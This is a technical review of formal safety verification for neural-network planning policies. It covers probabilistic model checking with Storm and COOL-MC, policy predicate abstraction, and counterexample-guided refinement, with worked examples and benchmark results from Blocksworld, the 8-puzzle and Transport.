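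### What is lost when non-determinism replaces probability

To remove the probabilities from a model, a researcher replaces each operator that has several possible outcomes with one operator per outcome, all with the same label. For example, a move that drops a block with probability 0.1 becomes two moves, one that always succeeds and one that always drops the block, and the adversary picks between them. Every transition is now certain, so a fixed policy and adversary produce exactly one run from each start state. That run either reaches an unsafe state or doesn't, so the unsafety probability is 0 or 1, and the verdict is the same for every bound below 1.

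A small constructed example shows the effect. A policy makes three moves. Each of them drops a block with probability 0.1, and the second drop is unsafe. There are three unsafe paths:

- a drop on the first move and another on the second, with probability 0.1 × 0.1 = 0.01;
- a drop on the first and third moves only, with probability 0.1 × 0.9 × 0.1 = 0.009;
- a drop on the second and third moves only, with probability 0.9 × 0.1 × 0.1 = 0.009.

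The unsafety probability is their sum, 0.028, so the policy is safe for a bound of p_u = 0.05.

Suppose the modeller isn't sure about the gripper and allows for a drop probability of either 0.1 or 0.2 on each move. The model gets a second operator with the same label and the higher probability, and the adversary chooses between them. The worst choice is 0.2 every time, which gives an unsafety probability of 0.04 + 0.032 + 0.032 = 0.104 and makes the policy unsafe for the same bound. If the modeller removes the probabilities altogether, the adversary can drop the block on every move, so the unsafety probability is 1.

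| Assumption about drops | Unsafety probability | Safe for p_u = 0.05? | Worst-case safe? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Probability 0.1 on every move | 0.028 | Yes | No |
| Probability 0.1 or 0.2, chosen by the adversary | 0.104 | No | No |
| Possible on every move, no probability given | 1 | No | No |

The policy fails worst-case safety in every row, since two drops are always possible. Whether it passes the probabilistic check depends on the estimated drop probability. If all three moves have the same drop probability, the policy passes when that probability is below about 0.135. An engineer who measured 10 drops in 100 trials could not rule out a true rate above 0.135.

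Non-determinism represents such doubts well, but it can exaggerate them. If only one of the three moves had the higher drop probability, the unsafety probability would be 0.046 and the policy would still pass. The model in the table cannot limit the number of bad moves to one, because the adversary chooses afresh each time. To impose that limit, the modeller would have to add a variable that records whether a bad move has already happened, which would enlarge the state space.

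The model can also be too optimistic. In the first row of the table, a drop on one move does not make a drop on the next more likely, but real failures often share a cause. Suppose the gripper is worn in half of all runs and then drops blocks with probability 0.2, while in the other half it never drops any. The average drop rate is still 0.1, but the unsafety probability is half of 0.104, or 0.052, just over the bound. A benchmark with one fixed failure probability per move leaves out shared causes, even if that probability matches the average drop rate.

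In 2026, Vinzent and colleagues checked three policies for the four-block task against a range of bounds. All three failed at p_u = 0, the worst-case requirement, so a worst-case analysis would have reported only that they were unsafe. The results differed at higher bounds. A cost-ignoring network with 64 neurons per layer passed at 0.2. A cost-aware network with 32 neurons per layer failed at 0.2 but passed at 0.3. With an applicability filter, the same cost-aware network passed at 0.5, but the verifier couldn't decide 0.2 or 0.3 within 12 hours.

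### Risk that no policy can avoid

A policy may fail a bound because it acts badly or because the task is dangerous whatever it does. Jain and colleagues separate these cases for worst-case safety, using driving as an example. The policy isn't at fault if another object may run into the car whatever the driver does, but it is at fault if it accelerates towards a wall, because that danger was avoidable. They give each state a value of 1 if the policy can reach an unsafe state from there and 0 if it can't, then compare this with the lowest value that any policy has in the same state. The policy is at fault only where its value is higher than the lowest.

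The same comparison makes sense for probabilities. Suppose the three-move task above cannot be completed in fewer than three moves, and each move drops a block with probability 0.1. A three-move policy then has a 0.028 probability of at least two drops, which is the lowest unsafety probability of any policy that completes the task. A second policy that reaches the same arrangement in five moves has an unsafety probability of about 0.081. Both policies pass a bound of 0.1, although the second runs almost three times the necessary risk, and both fail a bound of 0.02, which no policy that completes the task could meet. Only a bound between 0.028 and 0.081 distinguishes them, and choosing one requires some idea of the lowest achievable risk.

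The same applies to a slippery Racetrack. A safety requirement that allows a small probability of a crash is still impossible to meet if even the best policy is more likely to crash than that.

In many tasks a policy can avoid all danger by doing nothing, so the lowest achievable risk over all policies is 0 and comparing a policy against it is not useful. Jain and colleagues accept this for their purpose, and count a policy as safe if it cycles forever without reaching an unsafe state. A comparison of useful policies should take the minimum only over those that reach the goal, or that reach it with at least some required probability. In Exploding Blocksworld, this minimum is above 0 in many instances. In Triangle Tireworld it is exactly 0, because the long route is both safe and successful, so any risk a policy takes there is avoidable.

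For the 2026 benchmarks, Vinzent and colleagues report bounds on each policy's unsafety probability but not the lowest probability that any policy could achieve. This makes some results hard to interpret. For example, the lower bound of 0.1 for the Transport policies could reflect either poor choices by those policies or a risk that no policy could avoid. A truck that loads one package at a time never risks a drop, but the 2022 start condition allowed runs to begin with several packages already on the truck. If the 2026 version kept that condition, and if carrying several packages is enough for one to fall, then no policy could avoid the risk from those start states. A few such states would be enough to produce the 0.1 bound for every policy.

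## Exact computation with general probabilistic model checkers

The most direct way to find a policy's unsafety probability is to build every state the policy can reach and calculate the probability of an unsafe outcome from each one. This gives a single number that can be compared with any bound. Probabilistic model checkers do this routinely for ordinary models. With learned policies, the difficulties are including the neural network in the calculation and handling the number of states.

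### The calculation on four states

Suppose a hand has to put one block on top of another, and the relevant states are "ready", "holding", "done" and "unsafe". In "ready", the policy selects "lift", which leads to "holding" with probability 0.9 and to "unsafe" with probability 0.1. In "holding", it selects "stack", a label that two operators share. The first operator leads to "done" with probability 0.7 and back to "ready" with probability 0.3. The second leads to each of these two states with probability 0.5.

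The program takes the start state, "ready", looks up the policy's label there and adds the successors, "holding" and "unsafe". It then does the same for "holding", which adds "done". No unexplored states are left, so the model is complete. If "holding" also had a "table" action leading to a thousand other states, the program would build none of them, because the policy never selects that action.

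The next step is value iteration. Each state gets a value, which is the current estimate of its unsafety probability. The value of "unsafe" is 1 and all the others start at 0. In each round, the program replaces a state's value with the average of its successors' values, weighted by their probabilities. If several operators have the selected label, it takes the largest of their averages, which corresponds to the adversary's worst choice. Here the updates are:

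ready = 0.1 × 1 + 0.9 × holding

holding = max(0.3 × ready, 0.5 × ready)

| Round | ready | holding |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.100 | 0.050 |
| 2 | 0.145 | 0.073 |
| 3 | 0.165 | 0.083 |
| 5 | 0.178 | 0.089 |
| 10 | 0.182 | 0.091 |

The value of "ready" approaches 2/11, or about 0.182, so the policy is safe for a bound of 0.2 and unsafe for 0.15. Without the second "stack" operator, the value would be about 0.137.

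The values approach the true probabilities from below, because each round takes longer runs into account. This makes it hard to know when to stop the calculation. Suppose a policy repeats one move forever, with a one-in-ten-million chance of an accident each time. The true unsafety probability is 1, but the value after the first round is 0.0000001. A program that stops when a round changes no value by more than one in a million would stop after that round and report almost no risk. Some model checkers therefore also calculate an upper bound and stop when the two bounds are close. "Exact" here means that the calculation covers every reachable state, but Storm's result still has a small numerical error, as *Weight-Space Programming of Policies and Their Verification via Model Checking* (2026) notes.

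### Querying the network while the model is built

*COOL-MC* (Gross, Jansen and colleagues, 2022) connects Storm to trained networks. Whenever Storm reaches a new state, it calls a function that runs the network and returns the selected action. Storm then adds only that action's successors to the model. Because the network stays outside the model, a larger network slows each call but doesn't otherwise complicate the calculation.

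Tests of the tool ran on a laptop with 8 GB of memory. The tasks included a taxi that must not run out of fuel, a version of an Atari game, and a robot avoiding two moving obstacles on a grid.

| Task | States in the task | States under the policy | Building (seconds) | Checking (seconds) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Taxi | 8,576 | 252 | 4.8 | 0 |
| James Bond (Atari) | 172,032 | 159,744 | 1,997 | 0.3 |
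| Obstacles, 10 × 10 | 1,077,628 | 1,000,000 | 3,106 | 226 |
| Obstacles, 11 × 11 | 1,885,813 | 1,771,561 | 3,909 | 314 |
| Obstacles, 12 × 12 | 3,148,444 | 2,985,984 | 6,619 | Failed |

On the 10 × 10 grid, Storm ran out of memory while analysing the whole task, which has 119 million transitions. Restricting the task to the policy's actions removed only 7% of the states but three quarters of the transitions, and Storm could handle the rest. Building the model took roughly 2 to 19 milliseconds per state in these five cases, much longer than checking it.

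Value iteration computes a probability for every state, so it can also show where a policy goes wrong. On a small frozen lake where the ice often deflects the agent's moves, the trained policy fell into the water with probability 0.18. The agent was in danger only after slipping sideways from one square, which left it with a 0.76 chance of reaching the goal. If it moved down from that square as intended, it was safe for the rest of the run.

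Gross and Spieker (2024), in *Probabilistic Model Checking of Stochastic Reinforcement Learning Policies*, extended the method to policies that choose actions at random. Such a policy gives each action a probability π(a | s) in state s, so the probability of moving from s to s′ is

sum over actions a of π(a | s) × Pr(s′ | s, a).

In one example, a policy goes up with probability 0.3 and down with probability 0.7. Going up leads to state C with probability 0.8, and going down leads there with probability 0.4. The probability of reaching C in one move is therefore 0.3 × 0.8 + 0.7 × 0.4 = 0.52.

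The planning policies in these benchmarks always give the same action in the same state, so they don't need this extension. But Gross and Spieker's experiments show how simplifying a policy can affect verification. They compared the full calculation with the earlier tool's shortcut for random policies, which was to follow only the most likely action in each state.

| Event | Most likely action only | All actions the policy may choose |
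|---|---|---|
| Freeway: crossing the road safely | 0.7 (123 states, 2.5 s) | 0.7 (496 states, 11 s) |
| Freeway: going back to the start | 1.0 (21 states, 0.5 s) | 1.0 (272 states, 6 s) |
| Crazy Climber: a collision | 0.0 (8,192 states, 146 s) | 1.0 (40,960 states, 1,313 s) |
| Obstacles: a collision within 100 steps | 0.84 (625 states, 1.5 s) | 0.84 (15,625 states, 1,325 s) |

For Crazy Climber, a game about climbing a wall while objects fall, the shortcut gave a collision probability of 0 and the full calculation gave 1. This is probably because the calculation has no time limit. Even a rarely chosen dangerous action will eventually cause a collision if the policy keeps having the chance to take it.

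Gross and Spieker also had Storm analyse Crazy Climber without a policy. This produced the same 40,960 states in 0.4 seconds, compared with 1,313 seconds with the network. Nearly all of the 1,313 seconds were therefore spent running the network, which had 1,024 neurons in each of its two layers, and passing its outputs to Storm.

The method requires a finite number of states and actions and a policy that chooses actions based only on the current state. The planning tasks with whole-number variables meet these conditions. Because the program needs only the policy's outputs, it can handle very different kinds of policy. For example, *Verifying Memoryless Sequential Decision-making of Large Language Models* (2025) uses a language model as the policy, and *Formally Verifying and Explaining Sepsis Treatment Policies with COOL-MC* (2026) applies the method to medical treatment decisions.

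### Writing the network into the model

In their 2026 comparison, Vinzent and colleagues used a different method, which needs no change to the model checker. They rewrote each network as an automaton and combined it with the automata that describe the task. The network's automaton calculates the outputs through internal steps and is then synchronised with the task automata, so that certain steps can happen only in both at once. For example, the task can take a "stack" step only if the network's automaton has calculated that "stack" has the largest output.

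The disadvantage is that the neurons become part of the model. A network with two hidden layers of 64 neurons each has 128 neuron values to calculate for every decision, while the six-block task has only 20 variables. The internal steps can also add intermediate states between moves.

ePMC and Modest accept variables with real-number values, so Vinzent and colleagues could encode the neurons directly. Storm, PRISM and PET don't. They need variables with a fixed list of possible values, such as the whole numbers from 0 to 7. For these tools, the researchers discretised the network, which means they rounded its values to a limited precision and stored them as whole numbers.

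Rounding can change the policy. If the program keeps two decimal places, outputs of 1.234 for "3" and 1.231 for "table" both become 1.23, and the rule for breaking ties may then select "table". If the hand is holding a block and the table is already at its limit, that choice makes the run unsafe. Errors in earlier layers can also grow, since an error of 0.005 multiplied by a weight of 4 becomes 0.02. The discretised network may be more or less safe than the original, so a result for one does not prove anything about the other.

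Vinzent and colleagues acknowledge that the discretised version may not match the original policy, but consider it the best available basis for comparing performance. When a run finishes, a researcher could check for differences by running the original network on every state the model checker reached and comparing the labels the two networks select. If all the labels agree, both networks produce the same reachable states and the same unsafety probability.

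### The 2026 results

The five tools came from a competition for probabilistic model checkers. Vinzent and colleagues gave each run 12 hours and 4 GB of memory, the same as for their own specialised method, and tried several ways of computing the unsafety probability:

- Explicit engines store every state separately.
- Symbolic engines store whole sets of states as binary decision diagrams, which are graphs of yes-or-no questions. These can be very compact if the states follow a regular pattern.
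- Partial exploration and a search algorithm called FRET-LRTDP try to find the answer without building every state.
- Abstraction refinement groups states together and splits the groups where necessary.

| Model checker | Network values | Methods | Instances solved (of 32) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Storm | Rounded | Explicit, symbolic, mixed, abstraction refinement | 1 |
| PRISM | Rounded | Explicit, symbolic, mixed | 0 |
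| PET | Rounded | Partial exploration | 0 |
| ePMC | Real numbers | Explicit | 0 |
| Modest | Real numbers | Explicit, FRET-LRTDP | 0 |

The only successful run used Storm's explicit engine on a six-block task, with a cost-ignoring network of 16 neurons per layer and no applicability filter. It took 180 seconds, while the specialised method took less than 80. The two results are not quite equivalent, because the specialised method showed that the original network's unsafety probability is above 0.95, while Storm computed a specific value for the rounded network.

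Storm solved a six-block instance but none with four blocks. Whether it can solve an instance depends more on how many states the policy reaches than on the size of the task. The six-block policy had no applicability filter, so impossible actions may have cut its runs short and kept the number of states unusually small.

### Would querying the network have worked better?

The comparison was a reasonable first test, because Vinzent and colleagues tried many configurations and found no other tools they could directly compare with their own. Related verifiers for learned policies did not support integer variables or this combination of chance and non-determinism. However, the model checkers were not designed for the encoding they were given, which Vinzent and colleagues themselves call "straightforward". This encoding failed under the limits tested, but exact computation may still be feasible,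 because querying the network instead of encoding it would have kept the neurons out of the model and made rounding unnecessary.

Storm could have handled the other features of the planning tasks. Gross and colleagues also analysed policies that allow several actions in a state, and Storm calculated the best and worst cases. When several operators share a label, the choice between them is open in the same way. A researcher can cover many start states by adding an artificial first state from which the adversary chooses where the run begins.

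The closest existing test is the enumeration program that Vinzent and colleagues wrote in 2022. It ran the networks directly and calculated no probabilities, yet it ran out of memory on every task except Racetrack. Running the networks directly therefore doesn't help if there are too many states to store.

For cost-ignoring policies, though, many of those states may be unnecessary. Neither the policy's choices nor the unsafety condition depends on the costs. If costs also have no effect on which moves are possible or how likely they are to fail, a researcher could delete them from the model without changing the unsafety probability. What remains is the arrangement of the blocks or tiles, including any block in the hand:

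| Task | Arrangements |
|---|---|
| 4 blocks | 125 |
| 6 blocks | 7,057 |
| 8 blocks | 695,417 |
| 8-puzzle | 362,880 |

All of these are below the 1.77 million states that Gross and colleagues handled on a laptop. At their rates of 2 to 19 milliseconds per state, even the eight-block task would take about 25 minutes to 4 hours. Fifteen of the 32 instances have policies that ignore costs, including four that the specialised method could not finish in 12 hours. This estimate depends on how the 2026 models use costs, which could be checked in the model files, and deleting the costs might have helped the encoded networks too. The estimate is still a strong reason to test the querying method before concluding that these instances need a specialised verifier.

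Transport would be harder. If the 2026 version kept the earlier start condition, the program would have to store more than 11.7 million start states before following any moves. At 2 milliseconds per call, running the network on those states alone would take about six and a half hours, and 4 GB of memory would leave about 340 bytes per state.

For cost-aware policies, the costs have to stay in the model. With only ten possible cost values per block, the 7,057 arrangements of six blocks would become about 7 billion combinations of arrangement and costs. A policy may reach only some of them, but the failures in 2022 suggest that even those are often too many to list one by one.

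## Worst-case proofs by grouping states

A verifier can treat many states as a single state instead of listing them one by one. This technique, called predicate abstraction, dates from 1997. Vinzent and colleagues adapted it to learned policies in 2022 as policy predicate abstraction (PPA). Their original version ignores probabilities and, if it succeeds, proves worst-case safety.

### Groups instead of states

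The method starts from a set of constraints on the variables, such as "at least four blocks are on the table" or x ≥ y. Each constraint is true or false in a given state, and all states with the same truth values form a group, also called an abstract state. With k constraints there are at most 2^k groups, however many states the task has.

The verifier then builds a small model out of these groups:

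1. It finds every group that contains a start state.
2. For each such group G, each operator and each possible target group H, it asks an SMT solver whether G contains a state where the operator can fire, the policy selects the operator's label, and the outcome lies in H. If so, it keeps an abstract transition from G to H. The state that the solver found is the transition's witness.
3. It repeats the second step for every newly reached group until no new ones appear.
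4. If no reached group contains an unsafe state, the policy is safe.

The last step is valid because every real run corresponds to a path among the groups. Suppose the policy had a run from a start state to an unsafe state. Each state in the run belongs to exactly one group, and each step implies an abstract transition between the groups of its two states. The groups would therefore form a path from a start group to an unsafe one. If no such path exists, the policy cannot reach an unsafe state from any start state.

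The converse fails, because two consecutive abstract transitions may have different witnesses. On a map that shows only cities, a train arriving at one London station seems to connect with a train leaving from another. Likewise, a run may enter a group at one state while the only path to an unsafe state starts from a different state in that group. An unsafe path through the groups may therefore be a false alarm, also called a spurious counterexample.

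### A worked example with two variables

Vinzent and colleagues illustrate the solver's question with two variables, x and y, which each run from 0 to 5. The only constraint is x ≥ y, which divides the 36 states into 21 where it is true and 15 where it is false. One operator can fire when x ≥ y, and it lowers x by 1. To find out whether it can lead from the first group to the second, the solver looks for values that satisfy all of the following, where x′ is the value of x after the move:

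- x ≥ y, because the state must be in the first group and the operator must be able to fire;
- x′ = x − 1;
- not (x′ ≥ y), because the new state must be in the second group;
- x, y and x′ all lie between 0 and 5.

The values x = 1 and y = 1 satisfy these conditions, since x drops to 0. Ordinary predicate abstraction, which ignores the policy, would keep the transition.

PPA also requires the policy to select the operator's label. In the example, the network has three neurons with outputs n₁, n₂ and n₃, and n₂ belongs to this operator. The solver receives one equation for each neuron, plus n₂ > n₁ and n₂ > n₃. The original example leaves the weights open, so suppose that

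n₁ = max(y + 0.5, 0), n₂ = max(x, 0), n₃ = 0.

For whole numbers, this network selects the operator's label exactly when x > y. The operator can cross into the second group only from a state where x = y. No state meets both conditions, so PPA drops the transition.

Suppose that every state with x ≥ y is a start state, every state with x < y is unsafe, and the other two labels change nothing. The policy never leaves the start group, so it is safe from all 21 start states. Not every policy is safe on this task, because one that selected the operator's label at x = y = 1 would fail immediately.

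The technical report by Vinzent and colleagues uses strict comparisons between outputs, so a state where two outputs tie for the maximum satisfies the test for neither label. Exact ties are very unlikely after training, but a rigorous proof would have to cover them.

### Making the network affordable for a solver

Each ReLU neuron has two cases, so it can double the number of combinations, and the solver may have to work through them again for each possible transition. Vinzent and colleagues therefore start with tests that need less computation. One leaves out the network and checks only whether the task allows the transition. If it doesn't, there is no need to check the policy.

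Another test keeps the network but lets the variables take any real value instead of only whole numbers. This relaxation allows the use of Marabou, the solver specialised in neural networks. If no real-valued solution exists, no whole-number solution exists either, so the transition can be removed.

However, a real-valued solution may not correspond to any state. In the example above, Marabou could return x = 1.75 and y = 1, even though x cannot be 1.75 in the actual task. With these values, the operator would lower x to 0.75, which is less than y, and the network would select the operator's label because 1.75 exceeds 1.5.

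Branch and bound resolves such cases. The verifier picks a variable with a fractional value, here x, and calls Marabou twice, once with the extra constraint x ≤ 1 and once with x ≥ 2. If either call returns another fractional solution, the verifier splits again. The search ends when Marabou finds a whole-number solution or shows that every branch is impossible. In the example, every branch is impossible, so the transition does not exist.

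The verifier can also rule out some of the ReLU cases in advance. Since y is never negative, y + 0.5 is always positive, so n₁ is y + 0.5. Marabou derives such limits for the neurons of larger networks, and Vinzent and colleagues passed them to Z3, the general-purpose solver, to simplify its checks.

They compared five versions of the algorithm. The version that used only Z3 finished in only a few settings. Running Marabou's relaxed test first helped, and fixing neuron cases sometimes helped much more. The most important change was replacing Z3 with branch and bound using Marabou for questions about the network. A fifth version accepted fractional solutions without checking them, but it was only slightly faster, and its extra transitions could cause more false alarms.

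### The 2022 experiments

In 2022, Vinzent and colleagues still chose the constraints by hand. Each constraint compared one variable with a number, and the researchers added more step by step until the groups distinguished every value of every variable. They limited each run to 12 hours and 4 GB of memory.

Verification was fastest with an intermediate number of constraints, because having few left large groups and made questions about the network hard to answer, while adding many created too many groups. For the two Blocksworld tasks, the fastest runs used 40% and 56% of the full set of constraints, which captured everything except the costs of moving blocks. In these runs, the verifier proved all the abstract start states safe. With larger sets of constraints, PPA could be faster than ordinary predicate abstraction, because the policy visits only some of the groups that the task allows.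 These networks were small, so the advantage might not hold for large ones.

In the sliding-tile puzzle, the verifier proved 4,839 of 4,900 abstract start states safe. The puzzle also has 4,900 ordinary start states, so each abstract state contained exactly one. The result covers nearly 99% of the start states, but it doesn't prove the policy safe, because a run may begin in any of the other 61. Each of those could be unsafe, or the verifier could have raised a false alarm.

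Grouping did not help in Racetrack. The verifier could prove nothing there until each group had shrunk to a single state.

For comparison, the researchers implemented bounded-length search (bounded model checking), which uses a solver to check whether the policy has an unsafe path of one move, then two moves, and so on. The formula for a path of L moves contains L copies of the network, one for each decision, whereas PPA's solver queries never need more than one copy. The table gives the longest path length the search had checked when time ran out.

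| Task | 16 neurons per layer | 32 neurons | 64 neurons |
|---|---|---|---|
| Racetrack | 12 | 11 | 7 |
| 6 blocks, cost-aware | 6 | 5 | 4 |
| 8 blocks, cost-ignoring | 5 | 5 | 4 |
| 8-puzzle, cost-ignoring | 7 | 3 | 0 |
| 8-puzzle, cost-aware | 3 | 3 | 0 |
| Transport | 2 | 1 | 0 |

The search is useful when a policy fails early. It found three-move crashes for all three Racetrack policies, and in 73 seconds it found a two-move failure for the smallest cost-ignoring puzzle network. But if it finds nothing, the policy may still fail on a longer path. In Transport, delivering all the packages takes at least 29 bridge crossings, but the search never got past two moves.

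### Refining the groups after a false alarm

The choice of constraints largely determined whether a proof succeeded. In 2023, Vinzent and colleagues automated that choice. Their verifier starts with no constraints, so every state is in the same group. It searches for an abstract path to an unsafe state, then for a real run that follows that path. If it finds such a run, the policy is unsafe. Otherwise, it adds constraints that help rule out the path and repeats the search. This procedure is called counterexample-guided abstraction refinement.

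The task with x and y can show both kinds of false alarm. Suppose the operator's label is "decrease", and a different network selects it exactly when x ≥ 3. The only start state is x = 5, y = 2, written (5, 2), and states with x < y are still unsafe. The real run goes through (4, 2) and (3, 2) to (2, 2), where the policy stops decreasing x, so the policy is safe.

If x ≥ y is the only constraint so far, the abstraction contains a one-move path to the unsafe group, with (3, 3) as its witness. From the actual start state, one "decrease" leads only to (4, 2). The task's rules exclude the one-move failure under any policy, so this false alarm comes from the transitions.

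To remove the false alarm, the verifier works backwards from the unsafety condition. After the move, x < y is true exactly when x − 1 < y was true before it. Adding x − 1 < y as a constraint separates states one move from danger from those further away. The next two false alarms take two and three moves, and the verifier adds x − 2 < y and x − 3 < y in the same way.

The fourth alarm is a four-move run from (5, 2) through (4, 2), (3, 2) and (2, 2) to the unsafe state (1, 2). This time the task allows the run, but the policy does not select "decrease" at (2, 2). The abstraction kept the last transition because (2, 2) shares a group with (3, 3), where the policy does select "decrease". This kind of false alarm comes from the policy and does not occur in ordinary predicate abstraction.

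Vinzent and colleagues deal with it by witness splitting. The verifier compares the state the run reached, (2, 2), with the witness, (3, 3). For each variable on which they differ, it adds a constraint that is true of the first state and false of the second, in this case x < 3 and y < 3. It also traces both constraints back along the path, as it did with the unsafety condition. After four refinements, no path to an unsafe group remains, which proves the policy safe. With (5, 5) as the witness, the first new constraints would have been x < 5 and y < 5, and the verifier would have needed more rounds.

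An alternative, concretization exclusion, separates (2, 2) from every other state, not just from the witness. It was faster than witness splitting for 11 policies, mostly easier ones, but witness splitting solved three that concretization exclusion could not.

The verifier checks only one candidate run for each alarm, so it never needs a formula with several copies of the network. It may therefore dismiss an alarm that a different run would have confirmed. Vinzent and colleagues proved that it eventually reaches the correct verdict, because every refinement separates at least two states that were in the same group and the number of states is finite. The proof gives no useful limit on how long this takes.

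In the example, x < 3 describes exactly where the network's decision changes, while y < 3 is irrelevant. *Policy-Specific Abstraction Predicate Selection in Neural Policy Safety Verification* (Vinzent, Wu and colleagues, 2023) aims to leave out constraints like y < 3. Its method starts at the witness and uses Marabou to check, one variable at a time, whether moving that variable towards the other state could change the network's decision, allowing for the variables already set aside. If the decision cannot change, the variable adds no constraint. This sometimes made verification faster, but no version of the method was consistently best.

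### Results with automatic refinement

The 2023 experiments covered 27 policies, with the same limits of 12 hours and 4 GB. They excluded Racetrack because simple enumeration solves it. The table shows the results of using witness splitting and the time to each verdict. A dash means that the verifier did not finish.

| Task | 16 neurons per layer | 32 neurons | 64 neurons |
|---|---|---|---|
| 4 blocks, cost-ignoring | Safe, 9 s | Safe, 13 s | Safe, 82 s |
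| 6 blocks, cost-ignoring | Safe, 4 min | Safe, 5 min | Safe, 99 min |
| 8 blocks, cost-ignoring | Safe, 8.1 h | – | – |
| 8-puzzle, cost-ignoring | Unsafe, 5 min | Safe, 11.1 h | Safe, 11.7 h |
| 4 blocks, cost-aware | Safe, 6 min | Safe, 10 min | Safe, 7.0 h |
| 6 blocks, cost-aware | Safe, 40 min | Safe, 22 min | – |
| 8 blocks, cost-aware | Unsafe, 3 min | – | – |
| 8-puzzle, cost-aware | Unsafe, 2.2 h | – | – |
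| Transport | Unsafe, 1 s | Unsafe, 64 s | Unsafe, 1 s |

The verifier proved 14 policies safe and 6 unsafe, and left 7 undecided. The proofs needed between 19 and 128 constraints. The verifier solved 7 more policies when it prioritized exploring the groups whose truth values were closest to those of an unsafe state.

Vinzent and colleagues also rewrote the policies for nuXmv, a leading general-purpose model checker, and tried several of its algorithms. None of them proved any policy safe, but the basic bounded-length search found failures in five of the six unsafe policies, and a variant of that search found failures in all six. For three of the six, at least one nuXmv algorithm was faster than the specialised verifier.

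All six failures take four moves or fewer. The experiments therefore don't show how well either approach would find a failure that comes late in a run, and some of the seven undecided policies may have one.

### Adding the applicability filter

These proofs cover policies without an applicability filter, so the run ends if the policy chooses an impossible action. In 2024, Vinzent and Hoffmann extended the verifier to policies with this filter.

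The filter complicates the condition the solver must check. Without the filter, the policy selects label 2 over label 1 if n₂ > n₁. The filter adds a second case, where label 2 is also selected over label 1 if label 1 cannot be executed. A label cannot be executed if all its operators are blocked, and an operator is blocked if any part of its guard is false.

Marabou takes each either-or condition as a list of alternatives, which can become very long. In Blocksworld with six blocks, a block's label covers 11 operators, not counting the versions for failed moves. If each guard had three parts, there would be 3^11, or 177,147, ways to block all 11 operators at once. Vinzent and Hoffmann instead gave Marabou a separate condition for each operator, requiring that either n₂ > n₁ or one part of that operator's guard is false. The example then needs 11 conditions with four alternatives each. The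 verifier shortens them further by removing alternatives that are impossible within the current group.

These changes cut the time for one four-block policy from 11.5 hours to 40 seconds. With all of them, the verifier reached a verdict for 18 of the 27 policies, compared with 7 for the straightforward encoding.

| Experiment | Safe | Unsafe | Undecided |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2023, without filter | 14 | 6 | 7 |
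| 2024, without filter | 13 | 6 | 8 |
| 2024, with filter | 8 | 10 | 9 |

The two runs without the filter differ in only one policy, the 64-neuron cost-ignoring puzzle network. Its proof took 11.7 of the 12 hours in 2023 and did not finish in 2024.

Vinzent and Hoffmann found that this network and the 32-neuron network mentioned earlier were unsafe with the filter, although the 2023 proofs had shown both to be safe without one. Together, the two papers show that these networks, the only puzzle policies with a safety proof, were safe only because runs stopped early. With the filter, all six puzzle policies are unsafe. Some of the 4,839 start states proved safe in 2022 may have been safe for the same reason, since those policies had no filter either. The Blocksworld results are more reassuring, because the filter changed none of the verdicts that were reached both with and without it.

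The other change of 2024, ending each run at the goal, made no difference to any verdict.

### What a worst-case proof covers when actions can fail

A worst-case proof is stronger than any limit on the unsafety probability, because it holds at every failure rate and even if failures share a cause. The 14 safe policies from 2023 therefore satisfy every such limit.

However, the proof covers only the kinds of failure the model includes. All six four-block policies of 2023 were safe when a failed move only raised a cost, but that result doesn't show whether they are safe if the hand can drop a block.

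If a failure can directly cause harm, a policy usually has to avoid the risky action altogether to pass. In Blocksworld, it would have to avoid every move in which a dropped block could exceed the limit, and there may be no other way to reach the goal.

An "unsafe" verdict also does not indicate how likely the failure is. Vinzent and colleagues' 2026 extension of PPA keeps the probabilities in the abstraction, so the verifier can test a policy against a limit above zero on the probability of failure.

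## Proved bounds on the probability of an unsafe outcome

Vinzent and colleagues published the probabilistic version of PPA in March 2026. They built on *Probabilistic CEGAR*, by Hermanns, Wachter and Zhang, which in 2008 applied predicate abstraction to probabilistic models without a neural network. (CEGAR stands for counterexample-guided abstraction refinement.)

The 2008 experiments show when grouping states saves work. For a wireless network protocol, the model checker PRISM's model had 5.2 million states, while the abstraction had 34,000. Raising one of the protocol's limits increased PRISM's model to 12.6 million states and its running time from 93 to 302 seconds. Because the extra states had no effect on the highest probability, the abstraction stayed the same size and its running time rose only from 72 to 88 seconds. For a file-transfer protocol, most details seemed to matter. The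 abstraction had about 10,000 states, as many as the original model, and took 91 seconds compared with PRISM's 26.

Other researchers have proved probability bounds for learned policies under different assumptions. According to Vinzent and colleagues, some methods train a policy together with a guarantee, some consider only a fixed number of steps, and one is specialised for flight control. None of these methods accepts start conditions as complex as those of the planning tasks.

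### Groups with probabilities

In the six-block task, a state is unsafe when all six blocks are on the table. The verifier starts with the unsafety condition as its only constraint, so it begins with two groups of states, "safe" and "unsafe". Suppose one operator lifts a block off another. With probability 0.9 the block ends up in the hand, and with probability 0.1 it drops onto the table.

If five blocks are already on the table, lifting leads to the safe group with probability 0.9 and to the unsafe group with probability 0.1. If only three are on the table, both outcomes stay in the safe group. The abstraction therefore has two transitions for the same operator, and each leads to a probability distribution over groups.

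The verifier keeps such a transition only if a single state in the group can produce the whole distribution. In that state, the operator must be applicable, the policy must select the operator's label, and each outcome must lead to the right group. The SMT solver has to check these conditions together, because checking each outcome separately might combine a drop from one state with a successful lift from another, and the resulting distribution might not match any real state.

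The distribution also records which outcome leads to which group. Two outcomes that lead to the same group remain separate entries, with probabilities 0.9 and 0.1 in the example. The verifier can therefore trace a path through the groups back to a specific sequence of events.

An adversary has more freedom in the abstraction than in the real task, because it can in effect choose which of the group's states the system is in, as well as which operator to apply. In the example, it can choose a state with five blocks on the table at every lift. Each lift then has a 0.1 risk, and a successful lift leads back to the same group. Over an unlimited run, the unsafety probability of the abstraction is therefore 1, even though the real policy might take this risk only once.

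This extra freedom can raise the maximum probability of an unsafe outcome but never lower it, so the policy is safe if the maximum in the abstraction is at most p_u.

To find this maximum, the verifier uses FRET-LRTDP, which the general model checkers also offer. This algorithm builds groups as needed, whereas value iteration would require building every reachable group first. FRET-LRTDP stops when it has found an adversary and a start group with the highest possible unsafety probability.

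### From one path to a set of paths

In a worst-case check, a single path to an unsafe state shows that a policy is unsafe. But if the bound p_u on the probability of an unsafe outcome is 0.4, one path with probability 0.05 is not enough. A counterexample is therefore an adversary and a start group that together give an unsafety probability above p_u. To check whether the counterexample is real, the verifier collects unsafe paths until their probabilities add up to more than p_u.

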